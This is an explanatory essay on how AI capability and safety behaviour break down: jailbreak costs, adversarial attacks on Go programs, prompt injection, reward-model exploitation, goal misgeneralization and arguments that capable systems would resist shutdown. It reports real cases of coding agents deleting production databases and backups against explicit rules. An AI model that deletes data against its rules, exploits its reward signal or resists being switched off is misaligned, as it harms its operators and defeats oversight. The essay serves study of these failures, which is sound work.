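# Four Kinds of Brittleness in Arguments about AI Safety

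## What "brittle" means, and the claim that ability and safety are equally brittle

A brittle system performs well under some conditions and much worse once a condition changes. The word described a well-known shortcoming of the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. According to *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), these programs failed on problems just beyond their expertise. Today people on both sides of the argument over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe use the word. Some find brittleness reassuring because a system that breaks easily seems unlikely to carry out anything catastrophic, while others worry that whatever keeps the system safe might break just as easily.

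The two sides often have different faults in mind. An AI system can fail because someone searched for an input that breaks it, or because it met a situation unlike those in its training. It can also fail because errors accumulated over a long task, or because the same request produced a different output this time. A test for one of these faults can miss the others.

### Models, agents and rules

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, after "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). In sampling, the computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. As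 it approaches zero, the procedure described in *Large Language Models* (2026) always picks the most likely token. At ordinary settings, two runs from the same starting text can draw different tokens at some point, and everything after that builds on different text.

The probabilities come from training, in which a developer feeds the model a huge number of examples and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, until it gives the real next token a higher probability. The training distribution is the population of situations those examples came from, including how common each situation is.

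*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model running in a loop: the model produces a command, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's text, and the model produces the next command.

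People want agents to be capable and to behave safely. Capability is what an agent can get done when it tries, measured by its success at tasks. Safety behaviour is conduct it should keep to whatever the task, such as refusing harmful requests, respecting permissions and stopping when told. The two need separate scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for instance, measures how often an agent succeeds and, separately, the share of tasks on which it breaks none of the listed constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations.

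Suppose a company whose disks are nearly full gives an agent access to them and tells it to free up two terabytes and never delete backups. Freeing the space tests the agent's capability, and keeping the backups tests its safety behaviour. The agent can pass both tests, either one, or neither. Because backups are large, an agent that deletes them may free the full two terabytes, and a score based only on task success would count that run as a success.

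### Which bound?

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) defines a brittle system as one that functions well within some bounds and poorly outside them. This definition fits most uses of the word. The earlier *Brittle System Analysis* borrowed from the study of materials and expressed the same contrast as the ratio of performance within tolerance ("hardness") to performance outside it ("ductility").

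Lohn doubted that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, fit either half of the definition. They were not accurate enough even inside their bounds. The best image classifiers of 2020 still erred more than once in a hundred pictures, while a system that processes ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of about 0.99999997 to reach even the lowest safety level in aviation. To test performance outside the bounds, Lohn degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, including blurring, darkening and covering parts of the image, each at ten strengths, and ran five networks on the results. Accuracy fell faster for some changes than for others, but overall it declined gradually rather than suddenly. Those networks are very old by now, but the experiment is still a useful reminder that calling a system brittle doesn't establish how steeply its performance falls.

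A bigger gap in the definition is that it doesn't specify what the bound applies to. Lohn was thinking of how far an input departs from the training data, but there can also be bounds on the length of a task and the effort an opponent puts in. The storage agent might handle ten steps but not two hundred, even if every folder is familiar. An agent that withstands a careless prankster may not withstand someone who makes ten thousand attempts. The same request can also succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday purely because of the random draw, in which case the input hasn't crossed any bound.

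Definitions in current use settle the matter in different ways. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), brittleness is degradation when inputs depart from the training distribution, and the departure can take four forms:

- the inputs change, while the right answer for any given input stays the same
- the mix of answers changes, as when a rare condition becomes common
- the relation between inputs and right answers itself changes
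- an adversary picks the inputs in order to cause errors

This list suits someone designing a system that adapts, but all four entries concern which inputs arrive, so it omits failures from long tasks and from random draws. It also treats deliberate attack as one more kind of departure. Lohn likewise called such attacks, in effect, a subset of the wider problem, but noted an important difference: an attacker, unlike snow, can adapt to defeat a camera. Bengio and colleagues separate deliberate attacks from unintended failures. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, so a high "robustness" score on their tests gives no information about what an attacker could do.

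For arguments about AI risk, it makes sense to group the three departures that nobody designed, put attacks in their own category, and add the two kinds of failure missing from the list.

### Four definitions in one notation

Let x be everything a run starts from: the instruction, the state of the disks, and the contents of the files the agent will read. Let T(x) be the chance that, starting from x, the agent completes the task, and let S(x) be the chance that it keeps the rule. In the definitions below, p(x) can be either one.

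**Adversarial fragility** is failure on inputs that someone has chosen because they cause failure. Its measure is the lowest value of p(x), not the average, over A, the set of inputs an opponent can reach. If an opponent could plant any of a million documents on the company's disks, and the agent handles all but one of them perfectly, its average success is 99.9999% but its lowest may be zero. The minimum also depends on the size of A. Someone who can only email the company reaches fewer inputs than someone who can edit its files. If the lowest value a tester finds when searching A is 95%, the true minimum is 95% or less.

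**Distribution shift** is a difference, not chosen to cause failure, between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. Let P be the old population of inputs and Q the new one. The measure is the drop in the average of p(x) from P to Q. If the storage agent keeps the backups safe in 99% of test companies and 90% of real ones, the drop is nine percentage points. The drop can also be zero, or negative if real disks are tidier than the test ones.

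**Error compounding** is the fall in the chance of overall success as a task needs more steps. Let h₁ be the chance that step 1 brings a failure from which the agent does not recover, h₂ the chance that step 2 does so given that step 1 did not, and so on. These are hazard rates. The chance of getting through n steps is the product

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ),

which is p(x) for a task of that length. If every step carries the same hazard h, the product becomes (1 − h)ⁿ. A hazard of 1% leaves a 90% chance of success after ten steps and 37% after a hundred. Recovery is what makes the formula interesting. An agent that writes down a wrong total, notices and recounts has lost only a little time, and the slip never enters h. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a backup has nothing to recount.

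**Sampling variation** is the difference between runs of the same system on the same input x. The variance of the outcomes is p(x)(1 − p(x)), which is zero when the runs always agree and greatest when p(x) is one half. Rabanser and colleagues turn this into a consistency score, (2p − 1)², which ranges from 0 for a coin flip to 1 for perfect agreement, and average it over tasks. Two agents that each succeed 60% of the time can have different scores. If one always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.04. The company can work around the first agent's failures by giving it only the tasks it can do.

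A small spread doesn't rule out serious failures. An agent that keeps the backups safe in 999 runs out of 1,000 scores 0.996 for consistency, but a company that runs it a thousand times should still expect to lose a backup. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that show this problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If each run has a 90% chance of success, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is about 66%. Pass@k may be the right measure for a task that the company can retry, but a rule about backups requires pass^k.

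The four quantities can vary separately. For example, a deterministic agent, for which p(x) is always 0 or 1, has no sampling variation, but it has the worst possible adversarial fragility if an opponent can reach even one bad input. All four quantities assume a fixed model, so they do not measure changes in behaviour caused by further training. As Barolo explains, such training updates the parameters and so changes the probabilities themselves.

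### Eight ways for the storage agent to fail

| Kind | Task failure: the disks stay full | Rule violation: a backup goes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fragility | A saboteur tries hundreds of wordings for a text file until one makes the agent report that it has finished. | A saboteur tunes a note, left among the files, until the agent treats the backup folder as scratch space. |
| Distribution shift | The company's new storage service lists sizes in an unusual unit, and the agent deletes only tiny files. | An ordinary-looking folder is really a link to the backup drive, a set-up absent from the agent's training. |
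| Error compounding | A wrong total at step 30 carries through every later sum, and the agent stops far too early. | The agent copies some backups by mistake at step 12, and at step 90 deletes the originals as duplicates. |
| Sampling variation | Nine runs out of ten free the space, and the tenth ends after listing the files. | In one run out of a thousand, from an identical start, the agent draws a command that wipes the backups. |

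The example is invented, but parts of it have close real-life counterparts. The saboteur uses what Bengio and colleagues call prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database to hijack the agent that reads them. The linked folder resembles the accident in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. In TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a coding agent wiped the production database of a teaching site, DataTalks.Club, after trying to delete duplicates it had created by mistake.

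Other accidents are harder to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that in April 2026 another coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in a single call to its cloud provider. The provider helped resolve the problem, according to PC Gamer. Both are clearly failures of safety behaviour, but we can't determine p(x) from a single run. From the same starting point, the agent might have done the same thing every time or once in ten thousand times, and the two cases would need quite different fixes.

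### The symmetry claim

The symmetry claim is that capabilities and safety behaviours are equally brittle, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. In the notation above, whatever lowers T lowers S by about as much. People can draw opposite conclusions from this claim.

The reassuring direction of the claim is that a system that cannot do tasks reliably cannot do harm reliably. Bengio and colleagues came close to this in February 2026. They wrote that a loss of human control over AI would probably require agents to work on their own for long periods, and that the agents of the time reliably failed on longer tasks. They were describing those agents, not proposing a general law. They also reported that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so any reassurance from these failures would be temporary.

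The alarming version of the claim is that a system that can't do tasks reliably can't keep its rules reliably either. Cases like the Replit deletion, which Rabanser and colleagues open with, make this persuasive. Their measurements fit the claim less well, since recent models broke far fewer constraints than older ones but were hardly more consistent.

An agent can be both too brittle to be dangerous and too brittle to trust, because the two claims concern different kinds of harm. To copy the company's backups to an outside server unnoticed, an agent would have to get dozens of steps right in a row, so unreliability would make it more likely to fail. It could destroy the backups with one bad command. Someone making the first claim is probably thinking of the theft, and someone making the second is probably thinking of the deletion, so they could believe they disagree even if they agree on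 every fact about the agent.

Equal brittleness also wouldn't make the stakes equal. If T and S both fall to 90%, the agent fails to clear the disks one time in ten, which is a nuisance, and loses a backup one time in ten, which could ruin the company.

Whether T and S fall together is a separate question for each kind of brittleness, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for all of them. Snow affects both capabilities and safety behaviours. But a saboteur who wants the backups deleted looks for inputs that lower S, and may well prefer that T stays high.

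## Failures that an opponent searches for

Adversarial fragility depends on the worst input an opponent can reach. A high average score puts almost no limit on how bad that input can be, mainly because there are so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token messages, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Training covers a tiny fraction of them. On the rest, the model's behaviour depends on how well it generalises from its training examples, which nobody has checked.

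Ordinary testing is a poor way to find the gaps. If one message in a trillion makes a model break a rule, a tester who sends a million random messages has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. An opponent does better by using feedback. A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most a hundred tries. AI systems often give similar feedback. If a small change to the input makes the system slightly more likely to fail, the attacker keeps the change and tries another. Even sending the same request many times is a crude search.

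### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

The clearest demonstration comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

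KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program looks ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. The amount of looking ahead is counted in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in a similar way, except that it played a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run it on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. The adversary started with random parameters and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as its win rate rose.

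The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a new adversary against the patched program.

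The new adversary induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures all of it. It won 1,007 of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. At ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, an unpatched KataGo lost 36 of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

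This adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because KataGo evaluates the rings badly. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

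Players had been using KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited this weakness. Years of ordinary games provide a large sample, but only of the positions that people and programs reach when they are trying to play well.

### Patching one attack at a time

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. This stopped the existing adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, with about half as much computing power as before, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

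In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried more systematically to defend Go programs. They had good reasons to expect Go to favour the defender. The programs are far better than any human, an opponent has few legal moves each turn, and the purpose of the game is to beat a hostile opponent. A person can also teach a novice to avoid the ring attack.

The researchers tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developer's continuing training of the program on attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If this local processing caused the trouble with large rings, the replacement should have fixed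 it. After each defence, they trained new attackers against the finished program. The table also includes the May 2023 result and one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit research organisation where several of the researchers worked.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
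| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A human would see only slight differences between them and find them about equally easy to stop, but each defended program had learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning the general problem with rings. A quite different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits.

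The defences did reduce KataGo's losses, from 97% for the original to the 4% in the table at the same number of visits. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took eighteen times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that stopping any fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But an opponent doesn't have to use the attacks in the collection.

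The vision transformer's failure suggests that self-play is the likely cause. Two copies of the same program have the same blind spot, so neither learns to exploit it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later reported better results with a network that mixes the two designs. It cut the ring attack's success from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang's team. But those games came from the old adversary, and every defence above also did well against old adversaries.

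### What it costs to break a safeguard

KataGo has no safety behaviour, so all these attacks lowered its capability. The best measurements for safety behaviour come from language models, which developers train to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers also add separate models that monitor inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so a user can rely on it through a long project.

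The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. If nearly every system has some input that makes it fail, it makes more sense to measure how much work it takes to find one. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier one, using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

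The improvement is big but uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies described a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took roughly thirty minutes to five hours to break. Davies called attack time a rough measure, and it does depend on who is attacking and what they already know. But a thirtyfold gap within a single model is hard to explain by the attackers' skill.

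When the AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This is weak support for the view, held by some people, that the problem would fade as models became clever enough to recognise what an attacker was doing. Davies credited most of the progress to deliberate spending on defences such as extra training and monitoring models, and added that attackers had also become more sophisticated.

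*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI's researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, and based the estimate on an attacker using that toolkit.

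The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to break across every domain and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other weak model, cost about $278. The toolkit used in the report found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 figure is not a guarantee, because the toolkit recombines familiar techniques, whereas the British team's seven-hour attack was new. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* points out that people have broken language models with patterns that no automated search had found. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and for some models an expert's help increased the number of working jailbreaks about tenfold. Still, a strong but imperfect safeguard can deter an amateur who has only an afternoon to spend.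 The more serious limitation is that the amateur can try another model, so the two cheap results matter more to public safety than the two expensive ones.

All these figures concern models that a company runs on its own computers. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any monitoring. The developer also cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

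### When training is the opponent

The opponent can also be another AI model. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI argued that exploitable systems undermine many plans for making advanced AI safe, because those plans train one model against another model's judgement.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate some of a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the main model so that its predicted ratings go up. This is a search with feedback, and the reward model is in KataGo's position. If the reward model overrates a kind of bad answer, training pushes the main model towards it, although nobody intended an attack and the main model may not detect that it is exploiting an error. For instance, reward models have given high scores to gibberish.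 Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, which keeps the search closer to outputs that the reward model can score accurately.

FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as high for this method and for "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. It rated the risk as low to medium for models that only imitate human examples, since they gain nothing from a judge's mistakes, and for tools that inspect a model without training it. The essay gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These were subjective guesses, and "solved" meant only that nobody could in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

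A commenter in the essay's discussion thread thought this requirement on the judge was too strict, because training doesn't visit every possible output. The judge only needs to be accurate on the outputs the current model produces, and when the model starts producing outputs that the judge gets wrong, people can rate some of them and correct it. In the notation used earlier, FAR.AI wanted a high minimum over everything that training could reach, while the commenter wanted a high average over the present outputs, with the judge updated as those outputs change. On this view, a fragile judge means that people have to provide more ratings, and larger models seemed to need fewer of them. The commenter accepted that the human raters have to be hard to fool.

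FAR.AI's side answered that the extra ratings might be too expensive. The cost stays reasonable if the reward model learns a general lesson from each correction, but if people must correct nearly every exploit separately, they might as well drop the reward model and rate everything themselves. A model learning to outperform humans would also need much more training than one learning to use skills it already has, which gives it more chances to find the reward model's errors before anyone corrects them.

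The nine-round Go experiment partly supports both the commenter and FAR.AI. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just faced, roughly as the commenter expected. The final defender still lost to new attackers, as FAR.AI would have predicted. That second result matters less for feedback training than it first seems, because people use the trained model and can discard the reward model, so a weakness in the reward model that went unexploited during training does no harm afterwards.

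The important question, then, is what the main model learned from the mistakes it did exploit. The commenter expected those lessons to be harmless and easy to spot, such as a habit of giving slightly worse answers that customers would soon complain about. FAR.AI's side worried that even briefly rewarding the wrong thing could train in a tendency to work against people's interests, and that later corrections might teach the model to hide the tendency instead of removing it. The Go results can't settle that, since a Go program gains nothing by hiding a bad habit.

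### Who is looking, and what do they have to work with?

The symmetry claim is partly right here. KataGo's capability and the language models' refusals both worked well on average, but both failed when an opponent searched for inputs that would break them. Good average performance is therefore not enough to make either one safe.

But an attack can break a model's safety behaviour while leaving its capability almost intact. The AI Security Institute found that its jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to leave the capability alone, since a confused model couldn't help with the chemistry.

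Motives also affect which weaknesses we hear about. Many people want a chatbot to answer a forbidden question, for reasons that run from curiosity to terrorism, but hardly anyone gains from making it bad at algebra. If we know of many jailbreaks and few attacks on algebra, that mostly reflects where people have looked. Some attackers do gain from making a system fail at its task, such as a saboteur who wants the storage agent to leave the disks full or a spammer trying to get past a filter. A monitoring model is an awkward case because its task is to detect harmful requests, so an attacker who wants to break the safeguards around a chatbot may have to defeat the monitor's capability.

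Attackers who want forbidden answers can keep trying until they run out of money or the company closes their accounts. They can also choose the weakest model on the market. The company can patch any weakness it discovers in a hosted model, but attackers who download a model's parameters can search in private for as long as they like. Training has even better access to its judge, which scores the model's outputs at every step and changes only when people notice a problem and update it.

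All this would change if people had to resist a hostile AI system, because they would then want its capability to fail, and every exploitable flaw would help them. Another comment in the FAR.AI thread suggested that a system that can't resist manipulation might have trouble keeping secrets, such as the fact that it had already broken into a server. Could people find the equivalent of a ring attack on a system that was trying to take over?

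Wang's adversary played against a frozen opponent, could test any position, and could lose games without consequence. People facing a hostile system might have none of these advantages. The system could notice their failed attempts and respond, and if it were able to retrain itself, it could repair its weaknesses. The people facing it also couldn't switch to an easier target, as a jailbreaker can.

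They might practise on a similar system instead. The ring adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thought those rates understated the weakness the programs shared. All of them misjudged the same final positions, but the adversary had memorised sequences of moves that suited KataGo in particular. Humans who understood the idea adapted it to beat several other top programs.

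Even so, a 6% success rate is only useful to someone who can tolerate losing the other 94% of the time. The defenders would be best placed if they had an exact copy of the hostile system's parameters, which its developer might well have. They could then search in private, as Wang's team did, and act only when they had found something that worked, provided the system hadn't changed in the meantime.

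## Failures in unfamiliar situations

Most unfamiliar situations are unplanned. The storage agent might encounter a new kind of disk, folder names in Hungarian, or a run much longer than any in its training. The drop in average performance can come from two very different outcomes. Sizes listed in an unusual unit can leave the agent unable to do its task, so the disks stay full. When a link to the backup drive is disguised, the agent remains competent but does the wrong thing.

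### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of the second outcome is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained neural network agents to play CoinRun, a cartoon video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. A computer generated the levels, so the agents couldn't memorise one route, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

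The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't favour the first, and the second was apparently easier to learn. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its capabilities in the new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

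The difference is easy to miss in a success rate. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small lead may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than partial success at pursuing the coin.

To test whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the end wall, Langosco's team made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. But the critic, the part of the same system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of one agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

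Agents in other games learned other substitute goals. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all, including keys it didn't need.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. It compares how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and less than 7% for an agent that had memorised a route and got lost. But the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and nobody can run it on a language model.

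Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In the original training, the obstacles differed in every level, which taught the agent to play well, but the coin was always at the right end, so getting the coin and going right were never separated.

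Running past a coin is harmless, and these networks were tiny. But the researchers thought that in a more powerful system, this pattern might be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent with the wrong goal can use all its skill to reach very bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only have accidents.

### Does the world correct bad goals?

Nate Soares predicted a far larger version of the same failure in *A central AI alignment problem: capabilities generalization* (2022). He expects that some AI system will eventually generalise so far beyond its training that it masters subjects such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment (roughly, its pursuit of what its developers intended) will not generalise with it. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

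The main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, but those apes evolved hunger and a sex drive rather than a desire for descendants. Even once humans could reason about anything, they didn't start to eat and mate for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

Soares explains the difference by comparing good thinking to a well. Accurate, useful ways of thinking work nearly everywhere, so many different training tasks push a system towards the same ones, and once it gets close it slides in. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, and no similar well pulls a system's goals towards what people want. Acquiring these ways of thinking may even undo earlier safety training. If a system has learned to let its operators switch it off, and then becomes very good at working out how to get things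 done, it will see that being switched off gets in the way.

*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a simpler reason. When a system has a wrong belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it ("reality hits back"). Training doesn't correct a goal that fits every training case but not the wider world. The CoinRun agent is an example. If it had misjudged a jump, it would have fallen and learned from the fall, but misunderstanding the point of the game never reduced its reward in training. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues along similar lines that training favours simple solutions, and that this preference helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps "acting aligned".

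Beren Millidge reached the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). The main argument is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one. Children know what they want long before they can get it, and adults are much better at criticising than at doing. Reward models are often small additions to a much larger model. Language models also learn a great deal about human values as a by-product of training, because people write about them constantly. A judge can also be cautious and treat anything doubtful as bad, but an agent that has to act in an uncertain world can't rely on caution alone.

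A proof checker follows fixed rules, but judging a plan can require predicting its effects, which may be as hard as making the plan. The claim that models have learned what people value seems more convincing, and Millidge offers it as a reason to doubt that a more capable AI will misunderstand us.

Soares never said that an AI system would fail to understand us. In a footnote, Soares says that people who take comfort from language models handling moral dilemmas as well as other questions have misunderstood the worry, which is about what steers the system's actions. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts from trained habit. So Millidge could be right about the system's judgement and Soares about its motivation. For example, a CoinRun agent that could talk might correctly explain that the coin was the point of the game and still run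 past it.

A commenter in the thread *Will capabilities generalise more* disputed the claim that reality corrects beliefs but not goals, arguing that developers also train models on human preferences, which corrects bad values too. The reply was that ratings capture only what people approve of, and a model can raise its ratings by deceiving the raters. Another commenter thought people were reliable enough on the most important points, since nearly everyone can be trusted to say that they don't want to be killed.

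CoinRun suggests that both sides of this exchange missed something. The agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was perfectly accurate, so good ratings aren't enough. But adding a few training levels with the coin somewhere else corrected the goal, so feedback can correct goals, though only if training includes situations in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different actions. *AGI Ruin* argues that the most important such situation, a real chance to overpower the people in charge, can't be staged convincingly in advance. If that is true, this simple fix isn't available for that situation.

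The asymmetry also shows up within a single run, after training has ended. If the storage agent misreads the units, the disks stay full, so the agent can see that something is wrong and try again. If it follows a link and deletes the backups, the free space goes up, which looks like success to the agent.

Neither essay reports an experiment, and Soares's prediction concerns systems that can master whole sciences without training for them, so measurements on ordinary models can't refute it. Such measurements can test a more modest claim, that a model that remains capable in an unfamiliar situation also remains well behaved. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that this is often false, and offers a theoretical reason: the relationship between a task and the safe way to do it can be more complicated than the relationship between the task and doing it without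 regard to safety. For example, freeing disk space works in much the same way at every company, but the files that must be left alone differ.

### Sticking to a rule after the facts change

*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tests whether models change course when a new fact makes the cautious action harmful. In one example, an agent is watching a file server that shows heavy disk activity at the hour when a routine compression job is due. At first, the agent should log the activity and wait. Then a monitor shows the process scrambling files and adding ".locked" to their names, more than 4,000 of them in ninety seconds, which makes waiting dangerous.

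Their main test used 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from an existing safety benchmark, covering conflicts between an AI's own survival and human safety, rival claims on a scarce resource, and temptations to pursue a goal by evading oversight. For each dilemma, a language model wrote a short "situational update" that made the originally correct answer harmful and a different answer correct. Two people checked 88 of the updates and accepted 94.3%. For comparison, the researchers wrote similar updates for 200 commonsense questions unrelated to safety. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly kept its original answer after the update.

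Averaged over 12 models, the rate was 32.4% for the safety dilemmas and 15.1% for the commonsense questions. All 12 models did worse on the safety dilemmas. The gap was under one percentage point for Qwen3-32B, 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56 points for the small Llama-3.1-8B. High accuracy before the update did not predict how well a model would adjust to it. On the dilemmas about scarce resources, every model answered more than 90% correctly before the update, but afterwards the models kept the old answer in between 13.7% and 90.0% of cases.

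Moral dilemmas differ from commonsense questions in more than their subject, so Choi and Kwon also built 73 matched pairs, each with a safety scenario and a neutral one of the same format and similar length. The four models tested stuck to the old answer 11.9 points more often in the safety scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B accounted for most of the difference, while GPT-5.4 showed no statistically significant gap and Qwen3-32B showed none at all. No people checked these pairs, and the stakes within a pair may differ. The result suggests that the extra brittleness comes from how some models are trained and does not always accompany safety behaviour.

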